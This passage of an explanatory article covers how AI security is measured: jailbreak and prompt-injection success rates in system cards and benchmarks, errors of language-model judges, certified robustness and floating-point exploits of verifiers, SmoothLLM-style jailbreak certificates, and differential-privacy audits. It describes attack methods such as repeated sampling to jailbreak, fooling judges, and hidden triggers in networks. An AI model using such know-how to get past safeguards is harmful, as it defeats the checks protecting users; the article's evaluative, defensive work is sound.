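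Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. They asked each one 50 times at a high randomness setting and got a success rate of 83%. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best of them on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but some of the apparent effectiveness of elaborate jailbreaks may just come from repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to show that new methods beat plain repetition.

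### What developers report

Developers publish some of these rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's are among the most detailed. One from June 2026 lists tests by outside attackers, a live bug bounty, and adaptive attacks on assistants that write code, operate a computer or use a browser. The table gives some results from Anthropic's 2026 cards. VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6, and Schneier (2026) reported the others in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

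| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
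| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |

A model has no single attack success rate. The rate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 0% to 78.6% depending on what the model is doing. The figures from Gray Swan, a security company, are easier to compare because they come from one benchmark, where Sol was ten times as vulnerable as Opus 5 at 15 attempts. Schneier also compares 15 attempts on Opus 5 with a single attempt on Sol. Opus 5 did better even though its attackers had more chances, so the unequal numbers of attempts strengthen the conclusion that it is less vulnerable, whereas in the jailbreak comparison they misled readers.

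Models' rankings can change from one test to another. Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, did worse than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, with attacks succeeding 5.9% of the time within 15 attempts. But when Anthropic tested browser assistants without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 3.70% of the time against Opus 5. Both models were using extended thinking, which means they reasoned at length before acting.

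The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 2.3%, but attackers will look for a scenario that isn't among the 129. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported prompt-injection test, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

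Press reports can misstate what a figure measured. The Decoder attributes the rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for Opus 4.5 to a Gray Swan benchmark, while VentureBeat presents the same numbers as results for writing code. VentureBeat also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI test and report resistance to attack differently, so readers can't directly compare figures from their system cards.

A tester outside the companies can put everyone's models through the same test. Gray Swan, which says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, has begun publishing such results. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an Nvidia model. A gap that large is informative, but the 2.3% can't be ranked against the 2.0% for Opus 5 in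 July unless the attacks and the setup were the same.

### When a language model keeps the score

Researchers also have to decide whether each attack worked, and for chatbots they usually ask another language model to judge. Rando and colleagues warn that these judges are less reliable than people, and that many count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. Attackers can also fool the judge. A defence that filters replies using something similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score by blocking what the judge would have caught, while harmful replies that the judge can't recognise still reach the user. Deep and colleagues' filter and scorer had this problem even though neither was a language model.

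Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors distort the rate. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. On average the measured rate will be

*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

In their example, attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if *t* is 76% and *f* is 16% for the first system, while *t* is 90% and *f* is 30% for the second. Testers therefore need to know the rates of both kinds of error for each system, not just the judge's overall accuracy.

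False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If the true rate is 1%, and the judge detects 90% of successes but also counts 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be nearly 6%, and most of the recorded successes will be false. A researcher who knows *t* and *f* can solve the equation for α, but to estimate them someone has to grade a sample of replies for each model and each kind of attack, and few jailbreak studies do this. Error rates do vary between models. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often misclassified safe replies from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models.

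Some requests used to measure attack success may not break the company rules they are meant to break. One of the 160 requests in the study of 17 jailbreak methods asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case and that seven were borderline, so a model that answers the others has not been jailbroken.

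### Checking that the attack works

A low success rate may also mean that the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable mistake in how someone applied them. Besides looking for the signs of gradient masking, they recommend several checks:

- Double the number of steps in the search. If the success rate rises, the attack was stopping too early. White-box attacks on the image classifier usually need fewer than 1,000 steps, but some defences have required a million.
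- If the defence uses random numbers, fix them. An attack that still fails probably has a bug.
- Remove the defence but keep any other changes made to the model, and confirm that the attack now succeeds.
- Try a new attack on a model that is known to be weak, or build a weak one for the purpose.
- Compare the results with what is possible. An attacker who may change every colour value by half its range can turn any picture solid grey, so a classifier that seems to do better than guessing under such an attack points to an error in the test.

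They also want testers to combine the results of different attacks picture by picture. If one attack fools the classifier on 30 pictures out of 100 and another fools it on a different 30, an adversary can succeed on 60 by trying both, but a paper that lists the attacks separately will show a success rate of 30% for each.

These checks can expose a bad attack but can't prove that an attack is good enough. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence might pass all of them. Still, the first check is easy to apply to language models. If Deep and colleagues had stopped after 25 rounds, most of the defences would have looked strong, although the worst score among them had already reached 0.7. Doubling the test to 50 rounds would have broken two of them.

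### Bad data and changing models

A filter that screens e-mail for injected instructions is a detector, and researchers have studied the mistakes people make when testing detectors. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences, most of which used machine learning to detect threats such as malicious software. It looked for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data did not adequately represent the problem, at least in part. In 73%, the designers used information that would not be available in practice, for example by letting test data influence the training. More than half had an unsuitable threat model. The papers discussed only 22% of these problems.

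Arp and colleagues showed how unrepresentative data affects a detector of malicious Android apps. When the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, the detector found 96.4% of the malicious apps. When both came from Google's store, it found 84.6%. One of the features it relied on most was the address of Google's store, so it had partly learned to recognise where an app came from. An injection filter could have the same flaw if all its harmless examples came from one company's mail and all its attacks from a public collection.

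Another of the ten pitfalls is forgetting how rare attacks are. Suppose a filter catches 99% of hostile e-mails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one e-mail in 10,000 is hostile, the filter will raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it catches, and its owner may well turn it off.

With language models, it can also be hard to know which system was tested. In *Chasing Shadows*, a follow-up that shares several authors with the earlier study, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for nine pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security, and found at least one in each paper. One pitfall is failing to identify the exact model. Developers regularly update models without changing their names, and open models circulate in compressed versions. In the paper's experiments, both the version and the compression affected how well a model resisted jailbreaks. Evertz and colleagues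 recommend that researchers record the exact version, or at least the date of use.

A date helps readers interpret a result but does not let anyone repeat it. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the records from earlier work lacked the detail needed to recalculate the rates. They could do so because anyone can download and keep Llama 2. If the earlier researchers had used a closed model that its developer had since updated, the new experiments would have measured a different system.

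## Proved robustness to small input changes

Researchers can prove robustness to small changes in pictures as well as test it. A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no change within a stated bound alters the model's output. Unlike a record of failed attacks, a correct certificate also covers attacks within that bound that nobody has invented yet.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, stress that a certificate proves that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently labels a cat as a dog, a certificate shows only that it will make the same mistake on slightly altered versions of the picture. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly and that have a certificate for a given size of change. Certified accuracy is the lower bound on *R* in the example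 from the first section.

Robustness and provable robustness are separate properties. A model may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A simple linear classifier is easy to certify, but its certificates may cover only tiny input changes.

Owners can also compute certificates for pictures that arrive during use, without knowing the correct labels. If the model's label for an incoming picture stays the same under all changes up to a length of 0.6, and an attacker made that picture by altering another one by less than 0.6, then the model would have given the original the same label.

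### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that comes with certificates. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for the usual kind of noise. They measure a change by its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. The method has four steps:

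1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every colour value. The noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. Run the original classifier on each copy.
2. Take the label that comes up most often as the new classifier's answer.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound *p*A on the probability of the winning label under noise, and an upper bound *p*B on the probability of any other label.
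4. Compute the radius *R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)). No change shorter than *R* can alter the new classifier's answer.

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9, and −1.28 for 0.1. If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula works because changing the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud still largely overlaps the old one. The worst case is when the original classifier's errors all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. With two labels, a change of length *d* can then reduce the winning label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *d*/σ), but no further. In the example, a change of length 0.3 can cut it from 90% to about 75%, and it takes a change of at least 0.64 to bring it down to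 50%, where the answer may flip. The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone are not enough to certify a larger radius.

Random sampling can support a claim about the worst case even though an adversary doesn't choose attacks at random. The sampling only measures how the classifier behaves under noise that the defender draws, and the theorem converts that measurement into a statement about every change within the radius.

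A certificate can be wrong because the probabilities behind it are estimates. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each picture to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to bound its probability, and accepted a risk of at most 0.1% that a stated radius was false. Certifying 10,000 pictures this way could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

Sampling also limits the radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that the original classifier returns that label with probability at least 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. The radius is then about 3.8σ, even if the original classifier would never return any other label. To certify larger changes, the designer can draw far more copies, which increases the radius very slowly, or use more noise, which hides details that the classifier needs.

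Results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, show how noise reduces accuracy. For changes up to length 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the photographs, using a classifier that was right about 67% of unchanged ones. For changes up to length 3.0, they needed four times as much noise and certified 12%, while accuracy on unchanged photographs dropped to 44%.

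Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. Labeling one without a certificate, using only 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can make it decline more often by altering a photograph within the certified radius until the vote is almost even. The theorem rules out a wrong label within that radius but allows the classifier to decline to answer.

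### Proofs about the network itself

Smoothing replaces the classifier with a slower one, but other methods analyze the original network. An exact verifier treats the network as a system of constraints, and either proves that no permitted change alters the label or finds one that does. Katz and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, so the running time can increase sharply as networks grow. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes. Even networks within that limit needed special training that restricted what they could learn. Later verifiers split the problem into smaller cases and settle as many as they can with bounds that are quick to compute.

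Bounds that take little compute usually come from tracking the range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Each colour value starts as an interval. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights *W* and adds *b*, input intervals with centres μ and half-widths *r* become output intervals with centres *W*μ + *b* and half-widths |*W*|*r*, where |*W*| is *W* without its minus signs. The certificate is complete if the lowest possible final score for the correct label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label.

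These intervals are often much too wide because they leave out how values depend on each other. Say two neurons compute the same number, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but the computed interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2. After enough layers, the intervals may be too wide to prove anything. Designers therefore train networks to keep the intervals narrow. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods for training certifiable networks are based on interval bounds.

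A third approach limits how quickly the scores can change. A network's Lipschitz constant *L* is the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input. If the winning label's score exceeds the next highest by *m*, then no change up to length *m*/(*L*√2) alters the label, so a single run of the network yields both the label and the certificate. Finding *L* is hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but usually one far too large to be useful, so designers build each layer to have a constant of at most 1.

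Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network with one built this way on the same small picture. The ordinary network's top score led by 10.2, yet a change of about 0.07 in the worst direction wiped out the lead. The constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24. We therefore can't judge robustness from the size of the lead unless we also know how fast it can shrink.

Verification researchers benefit from a yearly competition run by third parties, which designers of ad hoc defences mostly lack. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a round in which eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The teams had to finalise their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test cases, and the organisers ran all the tools on hardware of equal cost. *The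 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on the next round, which again compared tools on speed and on the size of problem they could handle.

### Certified and attack-tested accuracy

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers of small colour pictures by how well they resist attack. Its limit on changes, 8/255 for every colour value, is the one in the classifier's threat model above. It runs a standard set of attacks on each model and lowers the score if somebody finds a better attack. These are some of its figures as of April 2026:

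| Model | Unchanged pictures | Under the best known attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 94.78% | 0.0% | None |
| Madry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | None |
| Top-ranked model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | None |
| Verifiably robust model (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

For the verifiably robust model, the upper and lower bounds are 0.4 percentage points apart. On a test set of 10,000 pictures, future attacks within the limit could fool it on at most 40 more. For the top-ranked model, the upper bound is 73.71% and nobody has proved a lower bound. Its true figure might be close to 73.71%, but upper bounds for other models have fallen after further testing. Madry and colleagues' method scored 47% when Athalye and colleagues tested it, and RobustBench now lists 44.04%. Another defence on the list scored 71.28% under the standard attacks and 64.20% after someone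 added adversarial examples made for a different model.

The difference between 73.71% and 32.24% arises mostly because the verifiable model had to be simple enough to prove things about. It mislabels 55% of unaltered pictures. Even for an owner who faces an attack on every picture, it would become the better choice only if attackers cut the top-ranked model's accuracy by more than half. Most owners would therefore do better with the unproved, top-ranked model, unless they have to guarantee something about attacks that don't exist yet. However, the verifiable model is from 2020, and RobustBench isn't designed to rank certified models, so newer certified models may do better.

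Recent work on Lipschitz networks reports higher certified accuracy on the same pictures, but for limits on the Euclidean length of the change. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists an earlier network that classifies 71.6% of unchanged pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy is 64.0% for changes up to length 36/255 and 49.0% for changes up to 108/255. *LipNeXt*'s own networks do better on nearly every measure, but not on certified accuracy at 108/255. Scaling them up further continued to raise accuracy on unchanged pictures but lowered certified accuracy.

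More data and computing power help both kinds of model, but the amounts needed are large. Brau and colleagues report that the best attack-tested result used 300 million computer-generated images and more than 10²¹ calculations. The model's designers estimate that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, and that reaching this level would take around 10³⁰ calculations, about a billion times as many. One study found that doubling the training set raises certified accuracy by about 5%.

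### Which changes the radius covers

The two kinds of limit are easy to confuse. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32 picture by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is far outside the radius of 0.64 in the smoothing example. That radius guarantees the label against changes of just under 3/255 to every value. A guarantee against changes of 8/255 with the same noise would require the original classifier to give the winning label on about 99.975% of the noisy copies.

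Researchers do convert guarantees this way. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) attributes leading results for per-pixel limits to the conversion. After conversion, however, the certified accuracy of 49.0% for Euclidean changes up to 108/255 covers changes of less than 2/255 per value, so it is a much weaker claim than it looks beside the RobustBench figures. The conversion weakens guarantees further for larger images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and changing each by the smallest possible step, 1/255, produces a change of length about 1.5, which is more than the ImageNet certificates for length 0.5 cover.

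However, the Euclidean limit also allows some changes that the per-pixel limit forbids. Within a length of 0.64, for example, an attacker can change one colour value by 64% of its range. A guarantee against one of these adversaries therefore covers the other only if somebody converts the limit and accepts the smaller number.

Neither limit measures whether a change alters what a picture means. Both usually exclude harmless changes such as the sideways shift mentioned earlier, and near the border between two categories they can allow a change that alters the correct answer. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere, since it has to change its answer somewhere. If a short extra stroke turns a handwritten 3 into an 8, a classifier that labels the 3 correctly and has a certified radius large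 enough to include the 8 would label the 8 as a 3.

### Rounding errors and deployed networks

Most of these proofs are about exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. In a common 64-bit format, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right can give 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. Doing the subtraction first gives 1.

Attackers can exploit these rounding errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, took a network that an exact verifier had declared robust on certain inputs and searched for altered inputs that proved the verifier wrong. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked even linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance to the nearest change of label. They found alterations inside the certified radius that changed the label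 more than 50% of the time for random linear classifiers, up to 23% of the time for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15% for a neural network. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) shows that smoothing has the same weakness, since the computer rounds both the picture and the noise.

Certifiers can also contain ordinary mistakes. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier*, Tobler and colleagues report that they found exploitable flaws in the published code for a well-known type of Lipschitz network. Brau and colleagues describe one demonstration in which the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits for changes up to length 1.58, although adversarial examples within that distance were common. They also warn that a standard method of estimating *L* approaches the true value from below, so stopping the calculation early makes *L*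 too small and the radius too large. Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a new certifier and using a program-checking tool to prove that its code meets its specification.

Even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly may describe a different network from the one in use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) demonstrate this in *No Soundness in the Real World* by adding a few neurons to a classifier of handwritten digits. These neurons compute a sum like the one above, and the result depends on the number format or the order in which the machine adds. Certain results make the network switch to giving wrong answers. One of these networks scored 0.11% when a graphics processor handled pictures one at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten at once.

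Szász and colleagues tested eight well-known verifiers, and all eight certified digits on networks whose misbehaviour depended on the number format. All eight also missed the hardest trigger based on the order of addition, though that trigger did not go off in any of the eight setups where the researchers ran the network. Every verifier caught the easiest order-based trigger, and four caught the middle one, which Szász and colleagues attributed to luck.

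Somebody has to build such a network on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that verified networks from honest designers often fail. The result matters most to a buyer who runs a verifier because the supplier may be dishonest, which is one of the better reasons to use one. Szász and colleagues offer no complete remedy. They expect a sound verifier will have to assume a great deal about the machine, such as a fixed number format and order of operations, and follow that order itself. A certificate would then hold only for a specific setup, and the owner would need a new one after changing the processor or even the number of images processed at once.

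### Certificates for language models

Extending these methods to language models is difficult. Attackers change words rather than numbers, so Euclidean length is a poor measure of how large a change is. Brau and colleagues add that attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, has no Lipschitz constant, because its output can change arbitrarily fast. Substitutes that have one exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based model certified for changes as large as those certified for picture classifiers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues have certified text models against up to a certain number of edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces a piece of the input.

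SmoothLLM adapts smoothing to defend against jailbreaks. It makes several copies of a user's prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. A jailbreak that ends in an optimised string of gibberish should stop working if a few characters change. Suppose there are ten copies, and the random changes have an 80% chance of disabling the attack in each. The chance that the attack fails in at least half of them is then about 99.4%. If the changes had only a 40% chance of disabling the attack in each copy, that figure would fall to about 37%.

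SmoothLLM's certificate therefore depends on how fragile the attack is. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the proof assumes that the hostile string fails whenever at least *k* of its characters change. An attacker who rephrases a request in ordinary language may have no such fragile string. Cohen and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, requires only a limit on the size of the change, which the designer can state in advance.

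*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that the assumption rarely holds in practice. As more characters changed, the success rates of two known types of attack declined gradually rather than dropping to zero. The paper proposes the weaker assumption that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once *k* characters change, and estimates the numbers from experiments. The resulting bound is more realistic, but it applies only to attacks that behave like the measured ones. It doesn't cover an adaptive attacker who looks for an attack that better withstands character changes.

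A newer method limits the attacker's changes directly, as certificates for pictures do. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, divide the input into a fixed part and a part that the attacker may alter. They hide a random selection of the second part in each run of the model, then combine the results. If a run includes only 20 elements out of 100, and the attacker has changed three, there is about a 51% chance that it includes none of the changes. The attack can't affect those runs, so if nearly all runs on the unaltered prompt end in a refusal, most runs on the altered prompt will too.

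Cheng and colleagues report that their method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on a Llama 3 model from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is a measurement and not part of the proof. The certificate covers only a limited number of changes to a given prompt. In the invented example above, changing five elements instead of three would leave only about a 32% chance of seeing none of them, and the argument would fail. An attacker who writes a new jailbreak from scratch, or sends the e-mail assistant their own hostile message, has changed the whole prompt, so the certificate does not apply.

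## Differential privacy and the audits that test it

Differential privacy protects training data with a proved limit on how much one record can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. This guarantee covers a whole training algorithm and holds against every attacker, whereas a certificate for a picture covers only one input and a limited range of changes. To satisfy differential privacy, an algorithm has to make some of its choices at random.

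Randomness can protect people who answer a survey about drug use. Suppose each person tells the truth with probability 3/4 and lies otherwise. Drug users then say yes 75% of the time and everyone else 25% of the time, so a yes is three times as likely from a user as from a non-user. No further analysis of the answer can reveal more about the person. The researcher can still estimate the share of users, *s*, because the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + *s*/2.

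### The definition

An algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and every set *O* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + δ.

When *M* is a training algorithm, *M*(*D*) is the model it produces from the dataset *D*. The two datasets might be a hospital's records with and without one patient. *O* can be any set of outcomes an attacker might look for, such as all models that are unusually confident about that patient.

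The parameter ε limits how much more likely the patient's record can make any such outcome. With ε = 0.1, the record can make it about 11% more likely, and with ε = 1, about 2.7 times as likely. In the survey, where the record is one person's true answer, ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

The parameter δ allows for rare failures. For a dataset of *n* patients, it should be well below 1/*n*, because an algorithm that picks one patient at random and publishes their file satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ of about 1/*n*.

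Differential privacy fits the form "for every adversary in class *A*" better than most guarantees in machine learning, because *A* includes every possible adversary. The inequality holds for every set *O*, so it holds for every rule an attacker could use to turn a model into a guess. It holds however much computing time the attacker has, whereas most proofs in cryptography have to limit that time. It also holds if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset and learns more after the model's release.

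Differential privacy guarantees less than its name suggests, because it limits only what a person's own record adds to what others can learn about them. A hospital's model can still show that smokers tend to get lung cancer, which reveals something about every smoker, including those who were never patients there.

### Limits on membership inference

Suppose an attacker examines a model and guesses whether a certain record was in its training data. Let *O* be all the models for which the attacker says "member". The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability of that answer when the record was there, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is its probability when the record wasn't. These are the two probabilities in the definition, so

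TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The definition also applies to the models for which the attacker says "not a member". With the two datasets swapped, it gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε(1 − TPR) + δ, and therefore

TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ)/e^ε.

Both limits apply to any attack, so the lower one is the effective limit. The table shows this lower limit when δ is close to zero and the attacker wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members.

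| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

With ε = 1, the attacker does little better than someone who guesses "member" at random 1% of the time. With ε = 8, the guarantee permits an almost perfect attack, though the true leakage may be far below the proved limit.

The same limits apply to more ambitious attacks. An attacker who can reconstruct a patient's whole file from the model can also tell that the file was in the training data, so a proof that rules out detecting the file also rules out reconstructing it.

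### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced the standard way to train neural networks with this guarantee, known as DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records, works out which change to the parameters would reduce the error on them, and makes a small change in that direction. DP-SGD adds two precautions:

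1. Form a batch by including each training record independently with a small probability *q*.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient, the list of numbers that shows how the error on that record depends on each parameter.
3. If the gradient's Euclidean length exceeds a limit *C*, shrink the gradient to length *C*.
4. Add up the gradients, then add normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every number in the total.
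5. Use the noisy total to adjust the parameters, and start again with a new batch.

The clipping in step 3 ensures that adding or removing one record changes the total by at most *C*, and the noise in step 4 hides a change of that size. Choosing batches at random also protects privacy, since any given record is absent from most of them. The designer enters *q*, σ and the number of rounds into accounting software, which adds up the possible leakage and returns ε for the whole run.

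The noise makes models less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. The best classifier it cites with an ε of about 1 was right 60% of the time, and getting above 80% took an ε of about 8. Classifiers trained without differential privacy exceed 99%. So designers who want a useful model often accept an ε at which the guarantee rules out very little, and hope that the actual privacy loss is smaller than the proven bound.

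### How an audit works

A privacy audit tests that hope by turning the first inequality round. If an attack achieves certain rates, then

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR),

whatever the designer has proved. An auditor picks a record that the model is likely to memorise, called a canary, and trains many models with it and many without. The auditor then runs a membership inference attack on all of them and counts the right and wrong guesses. Because the counts vary by chance, the auditor uses a cautious low estimate of the true-positive rate and a cautious high estimate of the false-positive rate.

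An audit gives a lower bound on ε. If that bound exceeds the ε the designer proved, either the proof is wrong or the program doesn't do what the proof describes. A claim of differential privacy is therefore easy to refute in principle. The designer fixed the class of attackers in advance, so they can't object that the auditor knew too much.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) refuted such a claim in *Debugging Differential Privacy*. They audited a new training method whose published code produced a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.9% accuracy and a claimed ε of 0.21, about thirty times better than the state of the art. As a canary, they used a picture of a digit with the wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models on the ordinary digits and 100,000 on the same digits plus the canary. Their attack classified a model as trained on the canary whenever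 the model's error on it was below 2.64.

The attack correctly identified 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and misidentified 174 of the others as trained with it. At that false-positive rate, an ε of 0.21 allows a true-positive rate of at most about 0.22%, but the attack achieved 4.9%. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a probability of error below one in ten billion.

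To avoid biasing the result, they chose the canary and the threshold of 2.64 in trial runs, then threw those models away and trained new ones for the test. They trained more than they needed, since 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

The error was in the code, which divided by the batch size one time too many when calculating how much one record could affect the result. It therefore added far too little noise. The designers accepted the finding and began adding more noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes.

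The ε an audit can demonstrate depends on the canary, the attack, and the number of models. Suppose a perfect attack produces no false positives in *n* models trained without the canary. The false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so the auditor can't demonstrate an ε above roughly ln(*n*/3). Unless the auditor assumes something about the shape of the distributions, the limit with 1,000 models is about 5.8, and demonstrating an ε of 8 takes about 9,000 models.

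### Proofs about one algorithm and code for another

Some faults are harder to notice because almost everyone shares them. Step 1 of DP-SGD selects each record independently, so batches vary in size and the same record can appear in consecutive batches. This is slow for large datasets and awkward on hardware designed for fixed-size batches, so most programs instead shuffle the whole dataset and cut it into equal batches. Abadi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they shuffled in practice but assumed independent selection to simplify the analysis. Others also shuffled and reported the ε calculated for independent selection.

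In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) calculated how much the method of selecting batches matters. In one example with 10,000 batches and the same amount of noise, independent selection gives an ε below 1.96, while shuffling gives an ε above 10.99. At a 1% false-positive rate, an ε of 1.96 allows attackers to identify at most about 7% of members, and an ε of 10.99 allows them to identify practically all. Shuffling is less private because its batches are fixed, so an attacker who knows the other records can recognise batches that contain only those and narrow down where the remaining record must be.

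Their calculation is for a simplified algorithm and a worst-case dataset. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) audited shuffling with settings used in practice. They took 101 combinations of noise, batch size and training length from two well-known papers, one on image classifiers and one on language models. In about two-thirds of the cases, the measured leakage was substantially above the ε for independent selection.

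In these audits, the attacker could set the gradient of every record in the dataset, which would ruin any real model. Annamalai and colleagues also tried an attacker who controls only the target's gradient and one other in each batch. The table shows some of their results beside those of the earlier audit.

| Audit | What the auditors tested | Claimed ε | Measured ε, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Digit classifier with a bug in its code | 0.21 | 2.79 |
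| Annamalai and colleagues | Settings of a language model, strongest attacker | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Annamalai and colleagues | Settings of a photograph classifier, strongest attacker | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| Annamalai and colleagues | Settings of a CIFAR-10 classifier, strongest attacker | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Annamalai and colleagues | Clothing classifier, batches of 100, weaker attacker | 1.0 | 3.46 |
| Annamalai and colleagues | Clothing classifier, batches of 1,000, weaker attacker | 1.0 | 0.96 |

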